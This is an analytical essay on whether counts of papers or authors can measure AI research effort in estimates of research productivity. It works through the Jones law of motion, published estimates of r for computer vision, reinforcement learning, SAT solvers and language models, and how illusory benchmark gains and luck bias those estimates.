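# Paper counts as a measure of AI research effort when many published gains do not hold up

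## Research effort, research productivity and why papers are counted

Research productivity is the amount of progress a field gets from a given amount of research effort. Economists estimate it to see whether new ideas are becoming harder to find, and AI forecasters have borrowed their methods to ask how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems took over the research. Any such estimate needs one series for progress and another for effort. For AI, the progress series usually tracks how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Effort is harder to observe, so several estimates count published papers or the people who wrote them. These counts are a particular problem in machine learning because many of the improvements that papers report disappear when someone re-tests them under fair conditions. A rising count therefore does not necessarily mean that more effort is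 going into real progress.

### Progress as effort times productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the rate at which a technology improves divided by the number of researchers working on it. If the rate holds steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in every area they studied, including crop yields, medicine, individual firms and the US economy as a whole.

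The number of "researchers" here is spending on research and development divided by the going wage for scientists, rather than a headcount, as Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review that takes its title from the debate it covers. An industry that spends $20 million a year when a scientist earns $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment and only 500 people work there. The original measure of effort therefore already covered more than people's time.

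Clancy finds wide agreement about the data but much disagreement about how to describe them. For example, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields grew from around 100 bushels to 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Bloom and colleagues, whose growth models work in percentages, would conclude that ideas for growing corn got harder to find. A critic can answer that the same effort kept adding the same 1.5 bushels. Other critics, such as Guzey and Rischel, whom Clancy cites, object to following single technologies at all. They argue that progress mostly means inventing new kinds of technology, such as cars instead of faster horses.

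### The Jones law of motion

The dispute over corn becomes easier to handle with an equation that treats the growing difficulty of research as a number to estimate. Charles Jones, one of the four authors of the 2020 study, proposed such an equation in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit it to data, write it as

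(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of the technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a starting year. If A has risen from 1 to 4, a quarter of the original computing is now enough. The term "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly inaccurate because A also includes gains from better training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the recent gain to data. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, which is its change per unit of time divided by its current level. I is the research input, meaning the amount of research effort that goes into the field in a period, by whatever measure one chooses. The constant θ (theta) adjusts for the units, so I can count papers singly or by the hundred.

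The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the current rate of progress responds to current research input. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of A. At λ = 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time partly repeat one another's work. Economists call this duplication effect "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. At β = 0, a constant number of researchers keeps A growing at a constant percentage rate. At β = 1, they add the same absolute amount to A each year, as in the corn case, and above 1 the yearly additions shrink. The two sides in the corn dispute disagree about whether "harder to find" begins at β above 0 or at β above 1.

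Over the long run it is the ratio of the exponents that matters. Bloom and colleagues call r = λ/β the returns to research effort: the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. It has a short derivation when A and I both grow exponentially. Write g_A and g_I for their growth rates. Exponential growth means that g_A is constant, so the right side of the law must be constant as well, and so must its logarithm, log θ − β log A + λ log I. A constant has a rate of change of zero. The rate of change of log A is g_A and that of log I is g_I, which leaves

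λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I.

Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input gives the growth-ratio estimate of r.

Suppose that the papers in a field double every three years and its algorithmic efficiency doubles every two. Over six years, papers double twice, to four times their initial level, and efficiency doubles three times, to eight times its initial level, so r = 3/2 = 1.5. We can check this against the law by setting λ = 1, which gives β = 2/3. Over the six years, A^(−β) falls from 1 to 8^(−2/3) = 1/4 while I rises from 1 to 4, so their product is still 1. The work is four times harder but receives four times as much effort, so efficiency grows as fast as before. If papers had doubled every eighteen months with the same gains in efficiency, r would be 0.75.

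Chip density has doubled more than twenty times since the early 1970s, while research input has doubled a little over four times, so r for chips is around 5. For the whole US economy, Erdil and colleagues compare productivity growth of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 with research input growth of 5.15%, which gives r of about 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, in the sense that β is above 0, but a doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of output for chips and roughly a quarter of a doubling for the whole economy.

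The growth ratio cannot recover λ and β separately. When both series grow exponentially, any pair of exponents with the same quotient fits equally well, and nearly exponential series are almost as unhelpful. In the US data, the two series are so highly correlated (0.974) that Erdil and colleagues estimate 67 yearly observations provide about as much information as three for separating λ from β. The ratio can also give a misleading estimate of r when growth is not yet steady and λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, the ratio was almost three times as high as the value from a full statistical fit.

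The value r = 1 matters once AI systems do the research. If they run on a fixed stock of computing, research input I rises in proportion to their efficiency A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and when r is below 1, progress slows down. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a second condition for an explosion, that researchers' labour can substitute well enough for the computing that experiments use.

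### Why papers became the measure of effort

The growth ratio needs only the growth rate of research effort, but even that cannot always be measured. Bloom and colleagues gave up on a number of cases for this reason. For example, a good historical series exists for the falling price of light, but research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and colleagues "simply did not know how to construct a research series" that covered everything relevant.

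Much of the leading AI research happens inside companies, which publish little about how many people do research or how much computing their experiments use. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried to measure effort directly from OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget. Their figures cover only 2022 to 2025, and they had to guess what share of research money goes on computing. They had no record of universities' research computing over time. Even the computing used for finished models is often unknown, which also limits the output series.

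Publications are public and go back decades in every subfield. OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, tags each paper by subject, so a researcher can count the papers tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning" in each year. Erdil and colleagues did this for four areas of software and counted unique authors. For two of them, linear programming and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true), the study period begins in the late 1990s, long before any staff figures from today's AI companies could begin. Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead, reasoning that some researchers are more productive than others and publish more. In economics, Bloom and colleagues had already used articles and clinical trials to measure medical research.

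Researchers who use paper counts acknowledge their faults. Ho and Whitfill point out that much AI research consists of people training models, and a paper count does not track those people directly. Counting by subject tag also misses relevant work in neighbouring fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on shortcuts between layers called residual connections, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers therefore leaves out part of the effort that produced the Transformer, but adding all computer vision papers would include many that have nothing to do with language models. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice of boundary matters most in a young field, because a narrow count starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. For the same progress, faster growth in measured effort gives a lower estimate of r.

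The data often cannot show which measure of research effort best explains progress when the law is fitted to each. Erdil and colleagues use a much easier test, which is whether an input measure explains progress any better than a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no influence. They report that in practice often no measure passes. The effective-researcher series for the US economy, one of the most carefully built in the literature, did not (p = 0.13). In the AI subfields, the output data amount to a single average growth rate, which is too little to test the fit at all. The case for counting papers therefore rests on judgment about what a paper represents.

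### What a paper stands for

In an invented example, a team proposes a new method of training image classifiers. They try fifty combinations of settings and report the best, which gets 84% of the images in a standard test right. The baseline, an older method run with its default settings, gets 82%, so the team publishes an improvement of two percentage points. A year later, another group tries fifty combinations of settings with the old method and also reaches 84%, so the published gain came from tuning the settings.

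An illusory gain is a published improvement that disappears under a fair re-test. One such test is to tune the baseline. Another is to run both methods with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, and see whether the difference is larger than luck would produce. Illusory gains can arise without cheating, because people naturally spend more time on their own method than on somebody else's.

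The team's paper stays in OpenAlex and still adds one to the count for its year. It belongs there as a record of time spent, because the team worked on it for months and research effort includes attempts that fail. Bloom and colleagues likewise did not subtract the salaries of chip engineers whose designs failed. Some evidence supports using paper counts as a rough measure of how many people are doing research. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author was remarkably stable through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, so most of the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors. That finding covers science in general, and machine learning may differ.

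A paper whose claimed gain does not hold up has no value as a record of an idea found, because it leaves algorithmic efficiency unchanged. Papers that do hold up vary widely in how much they add to knowledge, and Clancy observes that all the studies in the debate measure proxies for ideas rather than ideas themselves. Treating papers as records of ideas also makes paper counts look more like a measure of research output than of input, since ideas are what research produces. Economists have used patents to measure both.

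The database most directly records published claims. Their number can rise without anyone working longer or discovering more, for instance if researchers divide the same work among more papers or if comparing against a weak baseline becomes an easier way to get published. Ho and Whitfill prefer counting papers to counting authors because productive researchers publish more, but this assumes that extra papers reflect extra research. In their count, a researcher who publishes three papers with illusory gains in a year contributes three times as much input as a colleague who spends the year on one improvement that lasts.

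## Estimates that use papers or authors as the research input

Several studies have estimated the productivity of AI research, some by counting published papers and others by counting authors. They also measure progress differently, which matters because a paper with an illusory gain can distort the measure of progress as well as that of effort.

### Benchmark records as the measure of progress

The earliest estimate comes from *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 master's dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote the survey by Erdil and colleagues. It covers 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests such as labelling a fixed set of images. Of these, 56 measure progress in computer vision, and the rest come from natural language processing and from machine learning on graphs, meaning data about linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. According to *Innovation gets (mostly)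 harder*, another of Clancy's reviews for What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured research effort as the number of unique authors publishing on a topic in Web of Science, an index of journal articles, and on the preprint server arXiv.

The number of vision authors rose about tenfold but progress did not speed up, so each author was contributing less. Productivity also fell in the other two fields, and estimates of the fall range from 4% to 26% a year. At 26% a year, research productivity drops to a tenth of its starting level in under eight years, while at 4% it takes more than fifty.

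Progress on a benchmark here means a rise in the best published score, so the input and output series both come from the same literature. If the team's 84% in the invented image classifier example became the new record, their paper would add authors to the input and two points to the output, and the study would credit them with progress that came from tuning.

However, measuring output by record scores filters out many illusory gains. A paper that beats a badly tuned baseline but not the best published score adds to the input without changing the output series. I expect this case is more common, since most papers that claim an improvement do not set a record.

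Luck is harder to filter out. If many teams submit equally good methods and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best of ten scores will be about 0.5 points above the average, and the best of a hundred about 0.75 points above it. The record rises slowly as more teams enter, even though no team has a better method. A percentage score also has a ceiling. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors but adds only one point, so whether progress seems to be slowing depends partly on the scale.

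In their medical cases, Bloom and colleagues measured input and output from different sources. They counted publications and clinical trials as input. Their output, according to What's New Under the Sun, was years of life saved, calculated from the years of life lost to each disease. A worthless paper about cancer therefore raises the measured input but cannot affect the output.

Bad measurement could explain the whole fall in productivity only if the useful share of research had fallen sharply. What's New Under the Sun considers a version of this explanation for corn, where research effort rose between 6-fold and 20-fold. If researchers were as productive as ever, the share of their work that raises yields must have fallen by 83% to 95%, which Clancy finds hard to believe. In computer vision, the useful share of authors' work would have to have fallen by about 90%. That seems a lot to me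 too, though it is less absurd in a field where beating a weak baseline is enough to get a paper published.

Another weakness of benchmark records is that they rise when researchers train larger models. Besiroglu returned to computer vision with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson in *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, which treats scientists and computing as separate inputs. They studied two vision tasks and found that AI research depends notably more on capital, here computing, than other research does. Counting computing addresses one omission in the dissertation, but the models still come from published work, so the study relies on reported scores as evidence of progress.

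### One growth rate per field

Erdil and colleagues used estimates of efficiency instead of the benchmark records. For each of four fields, they combined a single average rate of improvement from earlier research with a yearly count of unique authors in OpenAlex. The table gives their estimates of r. I calculated the doubling times for the number of authors by multiplying the output doubling time by the growth ratio.

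| Field and period | Output doubles every | Authors double every | Growth ratio | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

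All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. At least three quarters of the probability lies above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, compared with not much more than half for linear programming.

The output figures vary in quality. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the figure measures sample efficiency, which is how much practice the program needs rather than how much computing. The figure for SAT solvers is inferred from one sentence. An earlier study had concluded that better algorithms contributed "at least as much" as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The r for SAT solvers, the highest in the table, therefore depends on the loosest measure of output. Since "at least" sets only a minimum, the true value could be higher.

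The interval for computer vision is surprisingly narrow for an estimate based on a single growth rate. The law of motion has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), and the fit adds a fourth for random variation. Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a spread of values considered plausible in advance, and gives more weight to the values that predict the data well. They deliberately chose a vague prior, so before they used any data on progress, the 90% interval for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5. One average growth rate narrowed this to between 0.82 and 2.42 for computer vision.

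Most of the narrowing comes from an assumption about how each field started. Leave out the random variation and suppose that the number of authors grows exponentially. If A and I both start at 1, integrating the law of motion over the whole period gives

A^β − 1 = k (I^λ − 1),

where A and I are now the final values. The constant k compares two speeds: how fast efficiency was growing at the start, and how fast it would grow in the long run at the same growth rate of authors. At k = 1 the field begins at its long-run pace. The equation then reduces to A^β = I^λ, and r is exactly the growth ratio. At k = 3 the field begins three times faster than it can sustain and then slows down, which means stronger diminishing returns and a lower r.

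A single average growth rate is consistent with both a field that grew steadily and one that started fast and slowed. For any value of r, some value of k reproduces the data, so the choice among these pairs depends on the prior. Erdil and colleagues scaled their prior so that steady exponential growth in both series was the typical case, which puts k near 1. That is why most of the medians are close to the growth ratios. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice of scale is "quite significant".

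The assumption matters less when a field has grown a lot. With λ = 1, raising k from 1 to 3 lowers r from 1.51 to 0.92 in linear programming, where efficiency rose only 9-fold (about three doublings) in twenty years. In computer vision, where efficiency doubled about thirteen times, the same change lowers r only from 1.45 to 1.24, because a fast start affects r less after more doublings. This also explains why the intervals are narrower in fields with more doublings. The upper end is about 3 times the lower end for computer vision, 5 times for SAT solvers, 8 times for reinforcement learning and 13 times for linear programming.

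These intervals don't include uncertainty about whether the number of authors correctly measures research input. The method assumes that it does, so a narrow interval means only that r is well determined if that assumption is true. Erdil and colleagues say that if their input measures are poor, the exercise is still useful as a demonstration of the method.

### From authors to papers

Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method a year later. They counted papers instead of authors and added language models, using the papers that OpenAlex tags with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. It also gives the three 90% intervals, but without naming the fields. The interval for language models is easy to identify because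 Ho and Whitfill say that it lies entirely above 1 and that its central estimate is the highest. I assigned the other two in the order in which the post lists the fields.

| Field | 90% interval for r, counting authors (2024) | 90% interval for r, counting papers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | no estimate | 1.07 to 3.21 |

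Ho and Whitfill describe their method as the same one that previous work used, but a paper count and an author count can grow at different rates. Adding up every author's papers gives the same total as adding up every paper's authors, so

papers = authors × (papers per author) / (authors per paper).

The number of papers grows faster than the number of authors when each person publishes more, and more slowly when teams get larger. Suppose vision researchers were each publishing twice as many papers at the end of the decade as at the start, in teams of the same size. The number of papers would have doubled about 10.2 times while the number of authors doubled 9.2 times, and the growth ratio would be 1.31 instead of 1.45.

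Both intervals that allow a comparison are lower with papers, as we would expect if the number of papers had grown faster than the number of authors. I would not put much weight on this, because Chan and colleagues describe the 2025 input as the number of unique authors, whereas Ho and Whitfill themselves write that they used the number of papers. If the 2025 input was papers, the difference between the columns must come from something else, such as newer data.

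The choice between counting papers and counting authors also affects how much illusory gains can distort the input. An author count gives everyone who publishes in a given year a weight of one, so it does not rise when each person publishes more papers, for example by splitting a project into three papers. It does rise when teams add people who contributed little. Someone whose only paper reports an illusory gain counts fully in both measures, so an author count also rises when more people publish results that do not hold up.

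The separate exponents are harder to believe than r. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averaged over the three fields. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would immediately multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, the reverse of the duplication effect. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. It also conflicts with a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, cited by Erdil and colleagues, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at a given moment. The estimate of λ is probably this high because the data constrain only the ratio of λ to β. The priors for both have a median of 1, and the fit reaches a ratio above 1 mainly by raising λ. In the 2024 estimate for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, so the data are also compatible with heavy duplication.

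### Spillovers and the edges of a field

Ho and Whitfill warn that their count for language models misses work borrowed from another field. The effect of such an omission on r depends on how fast that field grows.

Suppose that a field's own papers account for a share a of its effective research input and a neighbouring field's papers for the rest, in the sense that the true input grows at the rate

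a g_own + (1 − a) g_other.

If both fields grow at the same rate, this equals g_own, and leaving out the neighbour does not change the growth ratio. Chan and colleagues state the same condition in words. If instead the field's own papers double every year, the neighbour's double every two years, and each field accounts for half of the input, the true input grows only three quarters as fast as the field's own paper count, so a measured r of 1.5 should be 2.

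Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true returns are higher than their estimates for a similar reason. Their alternative measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and computing, leaves out academic research. AI companies nearly double their staff each year and universities grow more slowly, so adding universities would lower the growth rate of the input and raise r. They also mention a counterargument that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models. If so, outside research is a small share of the input, and including it would raise r only slightly.

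In an older field, accounting for spillovers can lower r instead of raising it. The number of authors publishing on linear programming doubles only about every nine and a half years. If solver developers borrow from faster-growing parts of computer science, the true input grows faster than the author count, and the true r is below the estimate.

Anyone who counts papers or authors has to decide which work belongs to the field, and OpenAlex tags are a less precise way to do this than they appear. Erdil and colleagues required both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" tags for computer vision, but only "reinforcement learning" for reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning count therefore includes work that does not use deep learning, even though their output figure for that field comes from a study of deep reinforcement learning. For the two older fields, they used one tag each,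 "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming". The linear programming tag presumably also covers papers that use the method to plan deliveries or schedule staff, without improving a solver.

An author count that doubles every 13 months grows about 600-fold in ten years. Requiring the "deep learning" tag probably inflates this growth a lot in computer vision. Deep learning was a small specialty in 2012, and many people who already worked on vision later took it up. Each of them enters the count as a new researcher in the year they switch, even if the total amount of vision research stays the same.

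The case for the narrow count is reasonable, since deep learning produced the efficiency gains that the output series measures. But deep learning researchers also used datasets, tests and ideas from the rest of computer vision. Besiroglu's author count for vision, which covers different years and databases, rose only about tenfold. If the input had risen tenfold over the same decade as the efficiency gains, the growth ratio would be 4.0 instead of 1.45. I do not think 4.0 is a better estimate, but using a different tag is enough to move r this far, without re-testing any individual paper.

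Bloom and colleagues faced a similar choice for crops and published both versions. According to What's New Under the Sun, a narrow count of research on breeding and engineering better corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold, while a broad count that added work on pesticides and fertilisers rose about 6-fold. Research productivity falls with either count. Erdil and colleagues give one set of tags per field and write that they had too little output data to choose in a more principled way. Reporting r for several sets of tags would show how much the estimate depends on that choice, though not which set is right.

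### Whether authors cause progress or follow it

The estimates also assume that researchers drive progress, but the causation may run the other way, because breakthroughs attract people to a field. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for their chess data, where the amount of research may depend on how promising the work looks. The problem seems at least as serious for computer vision, where the success of deep networks in 2012 brought in many new authors. If authors mostly enter a field because of progress, the growth ratio partly measures how many people a given amount of progress attracts.

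Economists usually isolate the effect of research on progress with an instrument, something that changes the amount of research but affects progress in no other way. An unexpected change in the number of student visas might be one, if it affected some fields more than others. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found no good one. In the other fields, an instrument would not help much, because a single average growth rate cannot show whether progress sped up after growth in the number of authors did.

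Because they use a single growth rate, Ho and Whitfill also have to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They consider the evidence for this weak and point out that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They would prefer a detailed time series of software quality.

Research computing also complicates these estimates because it grew quickly over the same years as the number of authors, and some improvements help mainly at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, which brings large gains when there is a lot of computing for training and small ones when there is little. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers will be too high for a world in which computing stops growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including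 them would raise r.

Error in the output measure may matter more than any of this. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. If input growth is held fixed, the highest growth ratio is therefore about ten times the lowest. Tadepalli measures the input by growth in laboratory staff instead of papers and estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This keeps illusory gains out of the input, but the interval still extends well to either side of 1.

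## How papers that do not hold up change the estimate

Illusory gains bias a paper-based estimate of r only if their share of published gains changes over time. If 70% of a field's papers from each year failed to hold up, the estimate would be the same as if all the papers had held up.

### Why a constant share cancels out

Let P be the number of papers published in a year and s the surviving share, the fraction of papers claiming an improvement whose improvement holds up when re-tested. Their product is the effective input, E = s·P. A field with 1,000 papers and a surviving share of 40% has an effective input of 400. Suppose for now that E is the research input that really drives progress. The Jones law of motion then becomes

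(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) (sP)^λ = (θ s^λ) A^(−β) P^λ.

If s is constant, s^λ is also constant and is absorbed into θ. Fitting the law to the raw paper count then gives the right λ and β but a value of θ that is too low. With s = 0.3 and λ = 1, it is 30% of the true value. Counting papers by the hundred would also change θ, and neither change affects r.

If s changes, the growth rate of the product is the sum of the two growth rates:

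g_E = g_P + g_s,

where g_s is negative if the share is falling. The true r is g_A/(g_P + g_s), but the paper-based estimate is g_A/g_P, so

(paper-based r) / (true r) = 1 + g_s/g_P.

When the share of papers that hold up falls, the number of papers grows faster than effective input, so the paper-based estimate of r is too low. The estimate is too high when the share rises. Only the proportional change in the share matters, so a fall from 60% to 30% has the same effect as a fall from 6% to 3%.

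### The size of the error in computer vision

Between 2012 and 2022, efficiency in computer vision doubled 13.33 times and the number of authors doubled 9.20 times, which gives the growth ratio of 1.45 that Erdil and colleagues found. If papers per author stayed constant, the number of papers also doubled 9.20 times.

The following shares are invented for illustration. If the surviving share fell from 60% to 30% over the decade, effective input doubled 8.20 times, one fewer than the paper count, and r is 13.33/8.20, or about 1.63. If the share rose from 30% to 60% instead, effective input doubled 10.20 times and r is about 1.31. Both values are well inside the 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42.

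Bringing r down to 1 would take a much larger change in the share of papers that hold up. Effective input would have to double as often as efficiency did, so the share would have to rise nearly 18-fold to add the missing 4.1 doublings. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, fewer than 6% of vision papers could have held up in 2012. If the share started near that limit, almost all vision papers would have to hold up in 2022.

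The same calculation gives very different results in the other three fields. The halved and doubled shares in this table are again illustrative.

| Field and period | Doublings of efficiency | Doublings of author count | Growth ratio | r if the share halved | r if the share doubled | Rise in the share that gives r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.31 | 18-fold |
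| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.66 | 2.68 | 1.20 | 3.3-fold |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 6.92 | 2.98 | 250-fold |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.51 | 2.88 | 1.02 | 2.1-fold |

Halving the share of papers that hold up changes r much less when the paper count has doubled nine times than when it has doubled twice. In linear programming, a doubling of the share over twenty years would bring r down almost to 1. Computer vision is the least sensitive of the four because its literature grew so fast. The error also shrinks if the share stops changing while the field keeps growing. If vision grew at the same rate for ten more years and the share stayed at 30%, the true r over the whole twenty years would be 1.53, much closer to the paper-based 1.45.

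Economists have made a similar correction for the US economy, where research input grew slowly. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, multiply the number of researchers by their average ability, just as E is the number of papers multiplied by the surviving share. They estimate that average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college and the research workforce drew on a less selected group. Part of their evidence is that researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

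With the correction, standard models predict a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. Ekerdt and Wu use a version of the law with λ = 1, in which that growth rate is r times the growth rate of the labour force, so r rises by the same factor. A similar halving raises r for computer vision by only 12%.

### Illusory gains in the measure of progress

Errors in A affect the estimate of r more directly. If a fraction u of the measured growth in efficiency is illusory, the true r is (1 − u) times the estimate. If u is one fifth, again an invented figure, r for computer vision falls from 1.45 to 1.16. It falls to 1 if u is 31%.

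Removing a fifth of the growth rate shrinks the total gain by much more than a fifth, because growth rates correspond to doublings. The measured gain over the decade is about 10,000-fold. Removing a fifth of the doublings leaves about 1,600-fold, so the efficiency estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than six by 2022. If it were too high by only a factor of two, r would fall to 1.34.

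Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by this much. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining, the main phase of training, to tenfold a year for the whole development process. The highest figure implies a growth rate 5.7 times the lowest. Some of that gap arises because the estimates cover different things, so it does not measure how much growth is illusory.

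Luck raises the best published score as more teams compete. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) calculate that if every entrant has a true accuracy of 90% and is tested on 3,000 items, the expected best score is 91.35% among 100 entrants, 91.73% among 1,000 and 91.96% among 5,000.

Luck also matters more as errors become rare. Suppose the true accuracy of every method rises from 90% to 95% while the number of entrants rises from 100 to 1,000. The true error rate halves, but by the same calculations the best published error rate falls from 8.65% to 3.76%, a factor of 2.3. If progress is measured in halvings of the error rate, about a sixth of the measured progress is luck.

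The same crowd of entrants can distort the input. If many of the additional papers report illusory gains, the surviving share falls and the paper count overstates the growth of effective input. Combining the two corrections gives

true r = (paper-based r) × (1 − u) / (1 + g_s/g_P).

The two errors cancel when the surviving share falls at u times the rate that papers grow. In the illustration, if papers also rise tenfold, a fall in the surviving share from 60% to 41% would exactly cancel the effect of luck. The estimate would be too low if the share fell further, and too high if it fell less. A crowded field therefore tends to produce errors that offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

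The calculation for equally good, independent methods probably overstates the role of luck. When Møllersen and Holsbø let methods differ in quality and make some of the same mistakes, the expected best score among 1,000 entrants falls from 91.73% to 91.01%, with the best true accuracy still at 90%. They expect the bias to shrink as a field matures and teams converge on variants of one model. If so, record scores would understate later progress. Records can also hide real improvements, because a new method with a true accuracy of about 91.1% has only a one-in-ten chance of beating the score expected from the best of 1,000 methods at 90%.

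### Random error and the two exponents

Paper counts also contain errors that follow no trend, such as those caused by a database changing how it tags papers. These errors hardly affect the growth ratio, which depends only on total growth. Counting 10% too many vision papers in 2022 would change r by about 1.5%.

Random errors matter more when someone fits the law to yearly data. Taking logarithms turns the law into a regression, in which the logarithm of the growth rate of A depends on log A, with coefficient −β, and on log I, with coefficient λ. Errors in log I add variation unrelated to progress, so progress appears to respond less to research and the estimate of λ shrinks toward zero. Erdil and colleagues give the extreme example of a change in patent law that alters the number of patents without changing the amount of research, which makes λ look very low when patents are used as the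 measure of research.

The shrinkage is worst when A and I rise together. With the correlation of 0.974 in the US productivity data, log A accounts for 0.974², or 94.9%, of the variation in log I. Only the remaining 5.1% helps to separate λ from β. Suppose, for illustration, that random errors make up 2.5% of the total variation in log I. If log I were unrelated to log A, this would lower λ by only 2.5%. Here the errors make up about half of the remainder, so the estimate of λ is about half the true value. In general,

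(estimated λ) / (true λ) = κ = 1 − q/(1 − ρ²),

where q is the share of the observed variation in log I that comes from error and ρ is the observed correlation.

The estimate of β changes too, because log A is correlated with the part of research effort that the lower λ no longer accounts for. If log I rises by b on average when log A rises by 1, then

estimated β = β − (1 − κ) λ b.

Near balanced growth, when both series grow exponentially at steady rates, b is close to g_I/g_A, which equals β/λ. Substituting this gives κβ as the estimate of β. Both exponents shrink by the same factor, κ, so their ratio r = λ/β stays the same. For example, if κ = 0.5, an economy with λ = 1 and β = 4 would appear to have λ = 0.5 and β = 2, but r would still be 0.25.

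For the US, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82 and β = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. If λ is positive, r is 0.251 with a standard error of only 0.056, so the data determine r much more precisely than either exponent.

When growth is far from balanced, r loses this protection. For the chess engine Stockfish, the full fit gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, but the growth ratio is 2.4. So b is roughly 1/2.4, or 0.42, while β/λ is 1.21. If these fitted values were true and random error halved the estimate of λ, the estimate of β would fall only to about 0.39, and the estimate of r would drop to about 0.50.

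This kind of error also makes it harder to show that research has any effect. It could explain why the test on the US series could not reject λ = 0, even if research drove all the growth.

Fluctuations in the surviving share, s, do not always shrink the estimate of λ. The classic result requires errors that are unrelated to true effort. If s instead varies by chance, independently of the number of papers and of A, then log E = log P + log s, and log s acts like extra randomness in progress. This makes the estimate of λ less precise but does not bias it toward zero. The estimates for the four software fields in the table have neither problem, because they do not use yearly data on progress.

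### Whether failed work belongs in the input

The corrections so far assume that E is the right measure of research input. But failed work also uses time and money, so an estimate of how much progress a larger research budget would buy should include it. Cunningham and colleagues include it by measuring growth in research effort as the growth of staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Their "return to research" is again a growth ratio. In their measure, a failed experiment counts as much as a successful one that costs the same, so a falling surviving share is a real reason why research has become less productive.

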